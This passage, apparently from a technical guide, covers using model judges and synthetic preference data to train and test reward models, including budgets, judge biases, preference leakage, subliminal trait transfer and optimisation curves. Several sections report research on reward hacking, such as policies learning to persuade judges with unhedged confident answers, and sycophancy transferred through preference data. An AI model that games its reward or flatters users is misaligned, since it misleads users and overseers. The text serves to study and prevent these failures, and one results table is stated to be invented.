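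A correlation of 0.7 between human and judge choices is hard to reach. If people and the judge each choose either side half the time, they must agree on 85% of comparisons to reach it. Agreeing on 75% gives a correlation of only 0.5. The evaluator used by Banerjee and colleagues had a kappa of 0.30 to 0.56 with the two human annotators. If kappa is treated as a correlation, which is reasonable when choices are balanced, that judge would make each human label worth between 1.1 and 1.5 labels used without the judge.

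### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can beat this formula when labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no and the human sample is random. They also showed that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates and its verdicts are right at least half the time. Such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many verdicts it gives.

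Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge rejects all ten wrong answers along with ten correct ones. Its verdicts are right 90% of the time, the same as if it had approved everything, but its ρ² is 0.44, so each human label is worth 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that approved a random 90% of the answers would save no human labels, even though it would agree with the truth about 82% of the time.

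The limit rises if the judge is better than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could make each label worth up to four labels used without a judge. Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on expert comparisons of chat responses. With yes-or-no verdicts, each label was worth less than two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

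The theorem's condition often fails in comparisons between two policies. For example, if a policy wins 55% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 75% of comparisons, the judge counts as more accurate than the policy. The general formula still applies, and it shows that the judge makes each label worth only about 1.3 labels.

Judges also cost money, which slightly reduces the saving. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out what share of comparisons to send to people when a judge scores all of them:

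share = √[ (judge price / human price) × E / (V − E) ]

Suppose the judge's scores are well-calibrated probabilities that have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, and a judge label costs 1 cent while a human label costs $1.30. People should then label 9% of the comparisons, which reduces the total cost of reaching a given precision by 40% compared with using human labels alone. If a human label costs $10, the share drops to 3% and the saving rises to 46%. When the judge's reliability varies, people should label a larger share of the difficult cases. If the judge's expected squared error is four times as high on one type of comparison as on another, people should label that type twice as often.

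### From evaluation to training

These limits concern evaluation, where the goal is to measure one average without bias. They don't directly limit how many human labels synthetic data can replace in training. Xu and colleagues cut human labelling by over 90% without contradicting the theorem, because they accepted the errors that remained in the unchecked labels.

The correction itself can carry over to a simple reward model. *Prediction-Powered Inference* also covers logistic regression, which has the same form as a Bradley-Terry reward model with fixed features. The corrected training loss would be:

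loss = average loss with judge labels on a large set + average of (loss with human labels − loss with judge labels) on a small set

A thousand human comparisons can measure a policy's overall win rate to within about 3 points, but a reward model has many weights, and the developer has to detect the judge's bias in each of them from a set this small. If only 1% of the comparisons involve a citation, the developer has ten examples from which to learn whether the judge overrates citations.

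Optimisation can also lead a policy to exploit errors that barely change an average. The factor of two is therefore a useful guide to the cost of testing, but it could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for training.

### A procedure for dividing the money

A developer should set aside money for human tests first, because without them there is no way to tell whether the rest of the budget was well spent. For example, if a carefully checked human comparison costs $10, a $50,000 budget would cover at most 5,000 of them.

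| Purpose | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot test of the judge | 300 human comparisons | $3,000 |
| Tests of four policy versions | 1,600 human comparisons | $16,000 |
| Synthetic training pairs | 50,000 to 100,000 pairs | $1,000 |
| Corrections to likely mistakes | 2,500 human comparisons | $25,000 |
| Random checks of confident labels | 500 human comparisons | $5,000 |

1. **Run the pilot.** The developer measures the correlation between the judge and people, separately for each main type of prompt. Where it is below about 0.3, the judge would save less than a tenth of the human labels in testing, and its training labels deserve little trust. Adding more judges may not help much. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that correlated errors can leave a large panel with few effective votes. If the errors of 32 judges had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the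 panel would be worth about three independent judges.

2. **Fix the size of the tests.** Detecting a win rate of 55% instead of 50% takes about 780 human comparisons for an 80% chance of success. With a judge at a correlation of 0.7, 400 are enough. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for other cases. Each new policy needs new comparisons, and both policies should answer the same prompts. In the translation study by Gao, Sicilia and Shi, using different prompts for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset. They also warn that the usual significance test can be too optimistic when the human sample is small.

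3. **Generate in stages.** The developer starts with about 5,000 synthetic pairs and doubles the number until performance stops improving. If it levels off early, a stronger generator or more varied prompts will probably help more than extra pairs.

4. **Give the human training labels a job.** Most should go to pairs on which the judge's votes are split or the reward model contradicts the judge. The other 500 should be a random sample of pairs on which both are confident, to catch errors that they share. If 5% of the confident labels are wrong, the sample will contain about 25 examples, often enough to recognise a pattern and rewrite the judge's instructions. The corrected pairs can also serve as examples in its prompt.

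5. **Compare against synthetic data alone.** The developer trains one policy with the human corrections and one without, then tests both on the reserved comparisons. After the results of Banerjee and colleagues, nobody should assume that the combination is better.

In this plan, synthetic pairs take 2% of the money and make up at least 94% of the training data. The best split changes with the budget. With only $1,000, a developer could spend $200 on synthetic pairs and $800 on testing. At $1.30 each, that buys 615 crowdworker comparisons, enough to detect a lead of about 6 points but too few to be worth training on. With $500,000, spending on synthetic data might hardly rise, because its benefits level off so early. Most of the additional money should go to people, particularly experts on the types of prompt where the judge was least reliable in the pilot.

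## How reward models trained on generated data go wrong

A reward model trained mostly on labels that no person has checked learns any consistent mistakes in them as if they were human preferences. Some of these mistakes also occur in human data, while others arise only when a model helps produce the data.

### The same error at any volume

Suppose that in 10% of pairs the longer response is padded and people prefer the shorter one. A judge picks the padded response in nine out of ten of these pairs and labels all the other pairs correctly. A careless person makes random mistakes on 10% of all pairs. The judge looks slightly better, since 91% of its labels are right, compared with 90% of the person's.

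Of 10,000 labels, 1,000 compare a padded response with a concise one. The person's labels favour the concise response by 900 to 100, so a reward model trained on them learns to score it 2.2 points higher. The judge's labels favour the padded response by the same margin, so a reward model trained on those learns to score the padded response 2.2 points higher instead. Both gaps have a standard error of about 0.1. With a million labels, the standard error shrinks to 0.01, which makes both estimates more precise but doesn't correct the judge's error. With β at 1, optimising against the reward model trained on the judge's labels multiplies the odds of a padded response against a concise one by nine.

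### Tastes that become rewards

Ordinary comparisons can't show how much a judge likes length for its own sake, because longer responses often contain more information. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues therefore built pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A language model exaggerated the feature in a response, then rewrote the result without it, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

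Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the sycophantic version in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people picked it in about half. Four reward models trained on a public collection of preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs across the five features, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

A small imbalance in the training data can cause a large bias in the reward model. In a sample of that collection, when only one of the two responses contained jargon, that response was preferred 54.4% of the time. This rate implies a score advantage of only 0.18 points, but a reward model that learns this advantage will always rank a response with jargon above an otherwise equal one without it.

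Reward models also favour the writing style of familiar model families, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). A policy built on the same base model as its reward model may therefore score higher regardless of the quality of its responses.

To reduce these biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the worse one. Further training on such pairs cut the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with no loss on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These reward models, unlike the three general-purpose judges, had already favoured flattery less often than people did, and the extra pairs widened that gap. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's preferences with people's before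 correcting it.

### Learning to persuade the judge

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including ways of making a weak answer more convincing. Removing one of these can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model, whose training labels came mostly from other models. They subtracted a length penalty from the score and increased the penalty across runs.

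The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. None of this happened without the penalty, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher. At their strongest setting, a 20-token caveat lowered the score by 1.6 points. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which could explain some of the lost accuracy. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter policy and a reward model that outputs only a score, so it is indirect evidence about judges that read and weigh arguments. A policy might raise its score from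 such a judge by adding praise for its own answer or a claim to have checked its sources.

People are misled by confident errors too, but a model judge is easier to exploit systematically because a policy can try millions of responses on it, and a trick that works once will usually work again. The most direct defence is to give the judge evidence that the policy didn't write, such as a reference answer, search results or the output of a program.

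Correcting the scores for one bias is less reliable. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. The correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but in one case the accuracy of best-of-n selection on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points. They also surveyed 30 works on reducing such biases and found none with enough evidence that it had removed one bias without strengthening another.

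### Preference leakage

A biased judge does more damage when a related model also evaluates the result. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied cases where the same model, or two closely related ones, produced the training data and evaluated the trained policy. The policy picks up tendencies from the model that produced its data, and the evaluator favours those tendencies, so the score rises without a matching gain in quality.

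In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each wrote responses to 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model was trained on each set. The three teachers then judged all the trained students. The leakage score is the percentage by which the win rate a teacher gives its own student exceeds the average of the win rates that it and another teacher give that student. If that average is 50%, a score of 23.6% means that the student's own teacher gives it a win rate of 62% and the other teacher gives it 38%. The table shows the scores for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral-7B as the student.

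| Source of the training data | Training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator wrote the responses | Fine-tuning | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the evaluator's responses wrote them | Fine-tuning | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the evaluator's series wrote them | Fine-tuning | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the same family wrote them | Fine-tuning | 2.8% |
| The evaluator labelled pairs of responses | DPO | 5.2% |

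The last row most closely resembles AI feedback. Its score corresponds to 53% from the related judge and 47% from the other judge, so labels alone leak much less than whole responses. Leakage also grew with the share of synthetic data, and Li and colleagues found no safe threshold.

The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero. Because the score detects only favouritism that the two judges don't share, this could mean either that neither favoured its student or that both rated the same habits highly. Using an evaluator from another company therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

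The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' writing, so the bias probably doesn't depend on recognition. Style and formatting explain much of it. When another model rewrote the responses to remove stylistic habits, the bias score for one pair of teachers fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. In a separate test on human-labelled pairs, Li and colleagues measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured its students than it wrongly favoured other models. Adjusting its scores with a held-out set of examples cut this difference from 17.8 points to 7.3, but warning it about the bias didn't help.

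Leakage can also affect experiments on preference data. In some of their tests, Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 both to label pairs and to evaluate the trained policies. This may have inflated the measured gains over the starting model, but the comparison between their two selection methods remains informative because both had the same advantage.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Training data can pass on a trait even when no single example shows it, an effect called subliminal learning. In the standard demonstration, researchers tell a model that it loves cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model on the numbers alone, and it sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

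Preference labels can carry such a trait too. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues had a neutral model write five number sequences per prompt. A copy of the same model, told to love cats, then acted as judge and scored each sequence by how much more likely that instruction made it. The researchers labelled the highest-scoring sequence as the better response and the lowest-scoring one as the worse. After DPO on these pairs, the first model's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than after neutral training. With the labels reversed, it was 7.9 points lower. The effect was about as large for lions but almost absent for pandas.

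This judge worked from internal probabilities. When Magistrali and colleagues asked for a stated choice between two responses, as developers usually do, the effects were weaker and often went in the wrong direction.

#### How small leans add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general explanation. For any behaviour that an instruction can describe, each response has a lean:

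lean = log P(response, given the instruction) − log P(response, without it)

A pair's lean towards a given behaviour is the lean of the better response minus that of the worse one. Almost every pair leans slightly towards or away from the behaviour, even if its text has nothing to do with it. Suppose the average lean is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1, which is too small to detect in a single pair. Over 10,000 pairs, the leans add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. Over a million, they add up to 20,000, with a standard deviation of 1,000. More data therefore makes the hidden signal easier for a model trained on it to pick up.

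Aden-Ali and colleagues searched ordinary preference datasets for the pairs that leaned most towards a particular behaviour and trained models on them. A model trained on a selection that contained no Spanish began to answer in Spanish. The effects also appeared in models from other families.

#### Sycophancy in a real pipeline

The open model Olmo 3 provides a realistic, unplanned case. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer, then objected to each correct answer. The 7-billion-parameter model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterward.

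The preference data contain almost no examples that could directly teach a model to give in to a user's false claims. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and none of those show the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one response in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

The student's sycophancy probably comes from the choice of teachers. For about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the response labelled better and a small one wrote the response labelled worse. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and reversing the labels reduced this to 0.6%. Across 15 further pairs of teachers, the ratio of the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Larger models are generally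 both more capable and more sycophantic, so some of this correlation may reflect differences in ability.

Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 preference pairs most closely associated with sycophancy, but the rate of sycophancy didn't fall. Training on about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs was enough to produce the full effect. Six other methods of training directly on preference pairs raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. The team didn't test explicit reward models or policies larger than 8 billion parameters.

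Using a range of teachers worked better. In the other large part of the data, GPT-4.1 chose the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. Training on that part alone caused less than half of the increase. Developers can also choose teachers that are about equally sycophantic, but they can match teachers this way only on traits they have thought to measure.

#### How serious the risk is

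Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the number-sequence effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One model named wolves 98% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 1% under another.

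The data may still contain the trait even when a model trained on it doesn't pick it up. Training the whole model also transfers the trait if the learning rate is well chosen and there are enough examples. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, recovered the trait even from datasets that had barely affected the models trained on them.

SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for the system prompt that best explains a dataset. It first fits a string of artificial tokens to the data, then asks the model to put them into words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best. Hu and colleagues applied it to 25,000 public preference pairs selected to convey malice, and one recovered prompt began "Imagine you're a malevolent AI." For almost every model they tested, at least one of three attempts described the hidden trait well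 enough for another model to identify it. Random pairs almost never produced a false alarm.

Unlike filtering, SALVE can catch traits that nobody has named. But its descriptions include invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates. Hu and colleagues also tested it only on data built to contain a trait, and a weak, unplanned signal like the one in Olmo 3 may be harder to find.

### Models that train on their own judgements

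In a self-rewarding loop, a model writes responses, judges them, trains on its own verdicts and repeats the process. Whether this helps depends on how well the model judges. Let p be the share of its answers that are correct, and q the chance that it picks the correct answer when exactly one of two is correct. If the next version reproduces the chosen answers, each round changes p by:

p × (1 − p) × (2q − 1)

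The share of correct answers rises when q is above one half and falls when it is below. After five rounds, a model that starts with 30% correct answers would reach 92% on topics where q is 0.8 but drop to 13% on topics where q is 0.4. If nine-tenths of the questions were on topics where q is 0.8, the overall score would rise from 30% to 84%, hiding the decline on the rest. The formula assumes q stays constant, but q could rise as the model learns or fall as the model becomes more confident in its errors.

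In the experiments by Magistrali and colleagues, a second round of training did not always strengthen a bias, although they used an outside judge. The effect for lions grew from 2.3 to 3.7 points with fine-tuning on the preferred responses, but shrank from 13.2 to 9.6 points with DPO.

Model collapse is a separate problem that can occur without a judge. When a model trains repeatedly on its own unselected output, rare facts and styles disappear first. If a style occurs in 1 of 1,000 responses and the next version trains on 1,000 samples, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. With 100,000 samples, that chance is close to zero. More samples therefore reduce this kind of loss, but they don't help when a judge consistently rejects the style.

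In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Lambert calls model collapse an outdated worry. Collapse mostly affects a single model that trains on its own unfiltered output. Developers avoid it by mixing in human data, using several teachers, removing duplicates and filtering for quality. For example, if a fifth of each new dataset is real, a style found in 1 of 1,000 real responses will still appear in at least 1 of 5,000 training examples on average.

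The same remedies work for self-rewarding loops only if they correct the judge. Filtering with the model's own judgement repeats the model's mistakes. A program that verifies answers brings q close to 1. People who are right 90% of the time can also reverse the decline in the example above if they label more than a fifth of the pairs on the topics where q is 0.4. Spreading the same number of human labels over all topics would have little effect on those topics.

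### One judge in place of many people

Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. Labels from randomly chosen people give direct answers a score advantage of 0.4 points. If the starting model uses both styles equally and β is 1, the optimised policy gives direct answers 60% of the time. If the labels instead come from a judge that picks the direct answer in 95% of pairs, the advantage grows to 2.9 points and the policy gives direct answers 95% of the time.

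However, training on human labels doesn't fully protect the minority preference. With β at 0.1, the resulting policy is direct 98% of the time. Strong optimisation makes a policy follow even a modest majority almost all the time, whoever supplied the labels. Human labels do still record the disagreement, which is never present in a single judge's labels.

Lambert and colleagues trace part of the problem to the history of reinforcement learning, which was developed for control tasks with stable, clearly defined goals. People's preferences change over time and, according to some economists, depend on their social setting. But the criteria a judge model applies stay fixed until its developer changes its instructions or replaces it.

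A developer could use several judges with different instructions, or train separate reward models for groups that disagree. Either approach needs enough human labels from each group to check that the judge or reward model represents that group's preferences. Without such a check, asking one model to play different people may only reproduce the model's stereotypes of them.

### What human labels share and what a judge makes easier

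Human labels contain many of the same biases. In the sample Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, annotators chose a response with list formatting over one without it 65.5% of the time. People preferred the flattering version in about half of the controlled pairs, although the flattery added nothing useful. Crowdworkers from a few countries can also share a cultural outlook.

A written standard makes some of these biases easier to find. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model made of separately weighted rubric items, fitted to choices that a Gemma model had made under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Adding a penalty substantially reduced how much ratings changed when users said they liked or disliked the same text. The penalty worked for all three models tested and for types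 of text left out of training.

Developers could fit the same rubric to human labels and find biases there too. But a model judge is cheaper to correct, because a developer can change its instructions and relabel the whole dataset for a small fraction of the price of new human labels. The corrected judge may still have faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and penalizing one bias may strengthen another, as the length penalty did.

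Inherited taste, narrowed values and persuasion are general problems of learning from preferences, and relying on a single judge can make them worse. Preference leakage and self-rewarding loops are specific to training on models' output or judgements. Hidden transmission is mostly a risk of generated data, but using a model to select from existing human preference pairs can also cause it.

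## Testing a reward model trained on synthetic data

A test made of synthetic pairs would miss many of the reward model's faults, because the model learned them from similar pairs. A team therefore needs evidence from outside its pipeline. It can start with a batch of human labels, then run tests that mainly need computing time, and finish with the most expensive tests, in which people grade the results of optimising against the reward model.

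### Agreement with fresh human labels

People compare pairs of responses, and the team counts how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. These comparisons must have played no part in making the training data, so the team can't reuse any that served as examples in the judge's prompt or helped decide which generated pairs to keep. Test prompts can also end up in the training data. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one popular Skywork reward model removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in RewardBench.

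If the reward model agrees with people on a share p of n comparisons, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 1,000 comparisons and 70% agreement, the margin of error is 2.8 points, so the true rate probably lies between 67% and 73%. Halving the margin takes 4,000 comparisons in total. The first thousand cost $1,300 to $10,000 at the prices given earlier. Each comparison should use a different prompt, since ten pairs that share a prompt usually provide less information than ten pairs with different prompts.

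A reward model that matches 70% of human labels can be more accurate than that score suggests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) puts agreement between labellers on Anthropic's early comparisons at only about 63%. At that rate, as calculated earlier, each labeller is right about 76% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would match only 76% of their labels, and one that matches 70% would be right on about 89% of pairs.

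A fixed accuracy threshold is therefore misleading. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge AI agents' work on computers, gives 90% as a common working threshold for a reward used in training. That may suit tasks that clearly succeed or fail, but no reward model could reach it on labels as noisy as Anthropic's.

The responses should come from the current policy, because the reward model's accuracy can be much higher on responses from older policies, as Meta's chat-character team found. Even then, the test measures only average accuracy. If the thousand comparisons cover ten types of prompt equally, the margin of error for each type is about 9 points. By the rule of three, a thousand checks without a failure can't rule out a flaw that occurs in 1 of 500 responses.

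### What RewardBench 2 measures

Public benchmarks are inexpensive to run and make it easy to compare reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the benchmark, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so random guessing picks the good one 25% of the time.

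The benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth part, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer over another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

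The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 82.9% in June for a judge built on a much larger Qwen model. Precise instructions remain difficult. The Skywork model scored 66.3% on them. In October, *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reported 55.0% for a small judge that can use tools and 41.9% for the next-best model in its comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not saturated.

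The Skywork result shows that a reward model can reach the top of this ranking after training mostly on machine-labelled pairs. But some of the benchmark's labels also come from models. In the factuality part, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, and the team spot-checked the results. In the part that tests staying on topic, a model altered the prompt slightly so that the bad responses would answer the wrong question, and the team checked the method instead of every example. These two parts contain 970 of the 1,865 prompts and make up a third of the overall score. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team generated training pairs in much the same way, so a reward model trained on such pairs has already seen examples similar to those in part of the benchmark.

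### How well benchmark scores predict training results

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. A reward model's benchmark score correlated with the quality of its choices at 0.87, so it explained about three-quarters of the variation in quality.

The link between score and performance was much weaker when Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 of the reward models. Models that scored from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest-scoring models did badly because they had a different base model from the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The scores are thus a good basis for rejecting low-scoring reward models but only a weak basis for adopting high-scoring ones. The team recommends copying a high scorer's training recipe instead of using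 the finished model.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the mismatch between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. One cause is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, even though some do not harm the policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weighted errors by their likely harm, which usually improved predictions of policy quality, though those predictions were sometimes still weak.

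In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that two judges with similar benchmark scores can produce very different policies. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 with two responses per prompt, which is easier than the usual four. The team then trained the same small policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

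The judges' written reasons differed more than their choices. In one example, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37% of its correct choices, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy had a correlation of 0.38 with the policy's later performance. The correlation was 0.92 when they counted only correct choices with sound reasons.

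Both correlations appear to be based on only seven judges, so the weaker one could reflect anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one. Gemini 3 Pro also generated the reference reasons, checked the judges' reasons against them, and scored best itself. Checking reasons is promising, but people should grade a sample of them, and the method can't be used on a reward model that outputs only a number.

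### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A reward model should rank two answers the same way after a paraphrase, a few typos or a change of layout. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to the original RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Every kind of model lost accuracy, and in many cases they did worse than random guessing.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading, so a reward model could tell them apart by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. The most accurate of the seven score-based models lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes they made to RewardBench, so the benchmark may not even have ranked the models correctly.

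A team can reuse its thousand human comparisons for this test. A language model paraphrases both responses in each pair, people check a sample to confirm that the meaning is unchanged, and the team counts how often paraphrasing reverses which response scores higher. The size of the score change also matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves. With β at 0.1, a paraphrase that scores half a point higher than the original wording becomes about 150 times as likely relative to it.

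Other tests vary style and substance separately. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks Chen and colleagues used for *RIGHTDIFF*, includes pairs in which the worse response looks more polished. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces RM-Bench scores for several generations of reward models. An older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 88.9% on the easy version and 42.1% on the hard one, so style often outweighed substance. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97.6% and 93.5%, which shows that newer reward models can be much less influenced by polish.

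If a reward model fails a rewording test, Wu and colleagues suggest training it to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult chat comparisons, this training cut the average loss of accuracy from 16.6 points to 8.7, though accuracy on the unaltered pairs also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Passing the test shows only that a reward model is consistent, since one that always prefers the longer answer will keep its choice through any paraphrase that preserves length.

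### Optimisation curves

To find out how the reward model holds up under optimisation, a team increases the pressure in steps and has people grade the responses at each one. Best-of-n sampling is the easiest place to start because it needs no training. The team generates 1,024 responses to each of 400 new prompts and scores them all. It then finds the winner among the first 4, the first 16 and so on. People compare each winner with an ordinary response to the same prompt, without knowing which is which. The figures in this table are invented:

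| Responses per prompt (n) | Average reward score | AI judge prefers the winner | People prefer the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 62% | 58% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 71% | 64% |
| 64 | 2.3 | 78% | 66% |
| 256 | 2.8 | 83% | 62% |
| 1,024 | 3.2 | 87% | 55% |

The reward score and the AI judge's approval rise at every step. Human approval peaks at 66% and then falls to 55%, losing more than two-thirds of the gain. With 400 comparisons per step, each human figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the fall is clear, but the true peak could be at 16, 64 or 256. A cautious team would stop at 16, which brings most of the benefit. The 2,000 human comparisons across the five steps would cost $2,600 to $20,000.

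A good best-of-n curve is only weak evidence of how the reward model will perform during reinforcement learning, which often moves the policy further from its starting point. The KL divergence for best-of-n is roughly log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 at n = 1,024. Best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to match a policy trained to a KL divergence of 10, though the comparison is rough. The team should therefore save the policy at regular intervals, train one copy well past the planned stopping point, and have people grade responses from each saved version.

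These curves depend on people recognising bad responses. If the policy learns to sound convincing, human approval can keep rising while accuracy falls. Including some questions whose known answers are hidden from the graders would reveal this.

### Searching for bad responses with high scores

Optimisation curves show when quality declines, but a team also needs to know what the reward model is overrating. The easiest check is to score three obvious failures for each test prompt: an empty response, a copy of the prompt and a good answer to a different question. None of these should normally score higher than a reasonable answer.

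Next, people read the 100 highest-scoring responses from the optimisation runs, with time and tools to check facts. The team can also train a throwaway policy with little or no KL penalty and read what it writes. Oh and colleagues found off-topic replies from the policies they trained against DeBERTa, the weakest of their reward models. When a user asked what naphthalene does, one policy replied with a remark about a presidential election. When another user accepted its offer of a list of techniques, it asked whether they were frustrated by how a school was treating their son.

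An adversary trained to find a reward model's weaknesses, like the one used to make adversarial training pairs, can search for them more systematically. Wu and colleagues expected attacks aimed at a particular reward model to do more damage than their 28 fixed changes.

One confirmed example proves that a reward model has a flaw, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the flaw is absent, because the result depends on how hard the team looked. A useful report therefore includes the number of responses searched, the search methods and the hours people spent reading.

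### When every part of the test is a model

If models write the responses, label the pairs and evaluate the trained policy, a good result may show only that the models agree with one another. Suppose that on a fifth of pairs the labelling judge and the evaluator both prefer a confident answer while people prefer a more careful one, and that both models agree with people on the rest. A reward model that matches the judge's choices 95% of the time will agree with the evaluator on 95% of pairs, but with people on only 77%. Preference leakage makes such shared preferences more likely when the models are related, but unrelated models can have them too.

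The budget experiment by Banerjee and colleagues used separate models as generator, judge and evaluator. The only human check came from two of the paper's authors, who judged 50 comparisons per task. The team also compared its evaluator with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. On helpfulness, the two models agreed 84% of the time, while the evaluator agreed with the two people 72% and 76% of the time.

But the models often agreed only because one side won most of the comparisons. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.44 between the two models, and 0.43 and 0.50 between the evaluator and the two people. So there is no sign that the models shared a strong preference that people lacked, although 50 comparisons could easily miss one.

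A modest human check can break the circle:

1. The team collects 400 new prompts from the people or setting the policy will serve.
2. The starting model and the optimised policy each answer every prompt.
3. People who had no part in making the training data choose the better answer. They don't know which model wrote it, and they don't see any model's verdict.
4. The AI evaluator judges the same 400 pairs, and the team compares its win rate with the human one.

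This check costs $520 to $4,000 and measures the human win rate to within about 5 points. If the evaluator prefers the new policy 70% of the time and people prefer it 58% of the time, the policy has probably improved, but by less than the evaluator's figure implies. If people prefer it only 48% of the time, the apparent gain may only reflect agreement between models. The team should repeat the check after each major round of training.

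In fields where people can't tell good answers from bad ones, independent evidence about a reward model trained on synthetic data has to come from reference answers, programs or experiments, because human labels can't provide it.

### Warning signs during training

Human checks are too expensive to run at every step. A few automatic measurements can indicate when one is due.

| Sign | What it suggests | Another possible cause |
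|---|---|---|
| Responses keep getting longer | The reward model overrates length | The prompts call for fuller answers |
| General ability falls while the win rate rises | The policy is exploiting the judge | Training on chat has weakened other skills |
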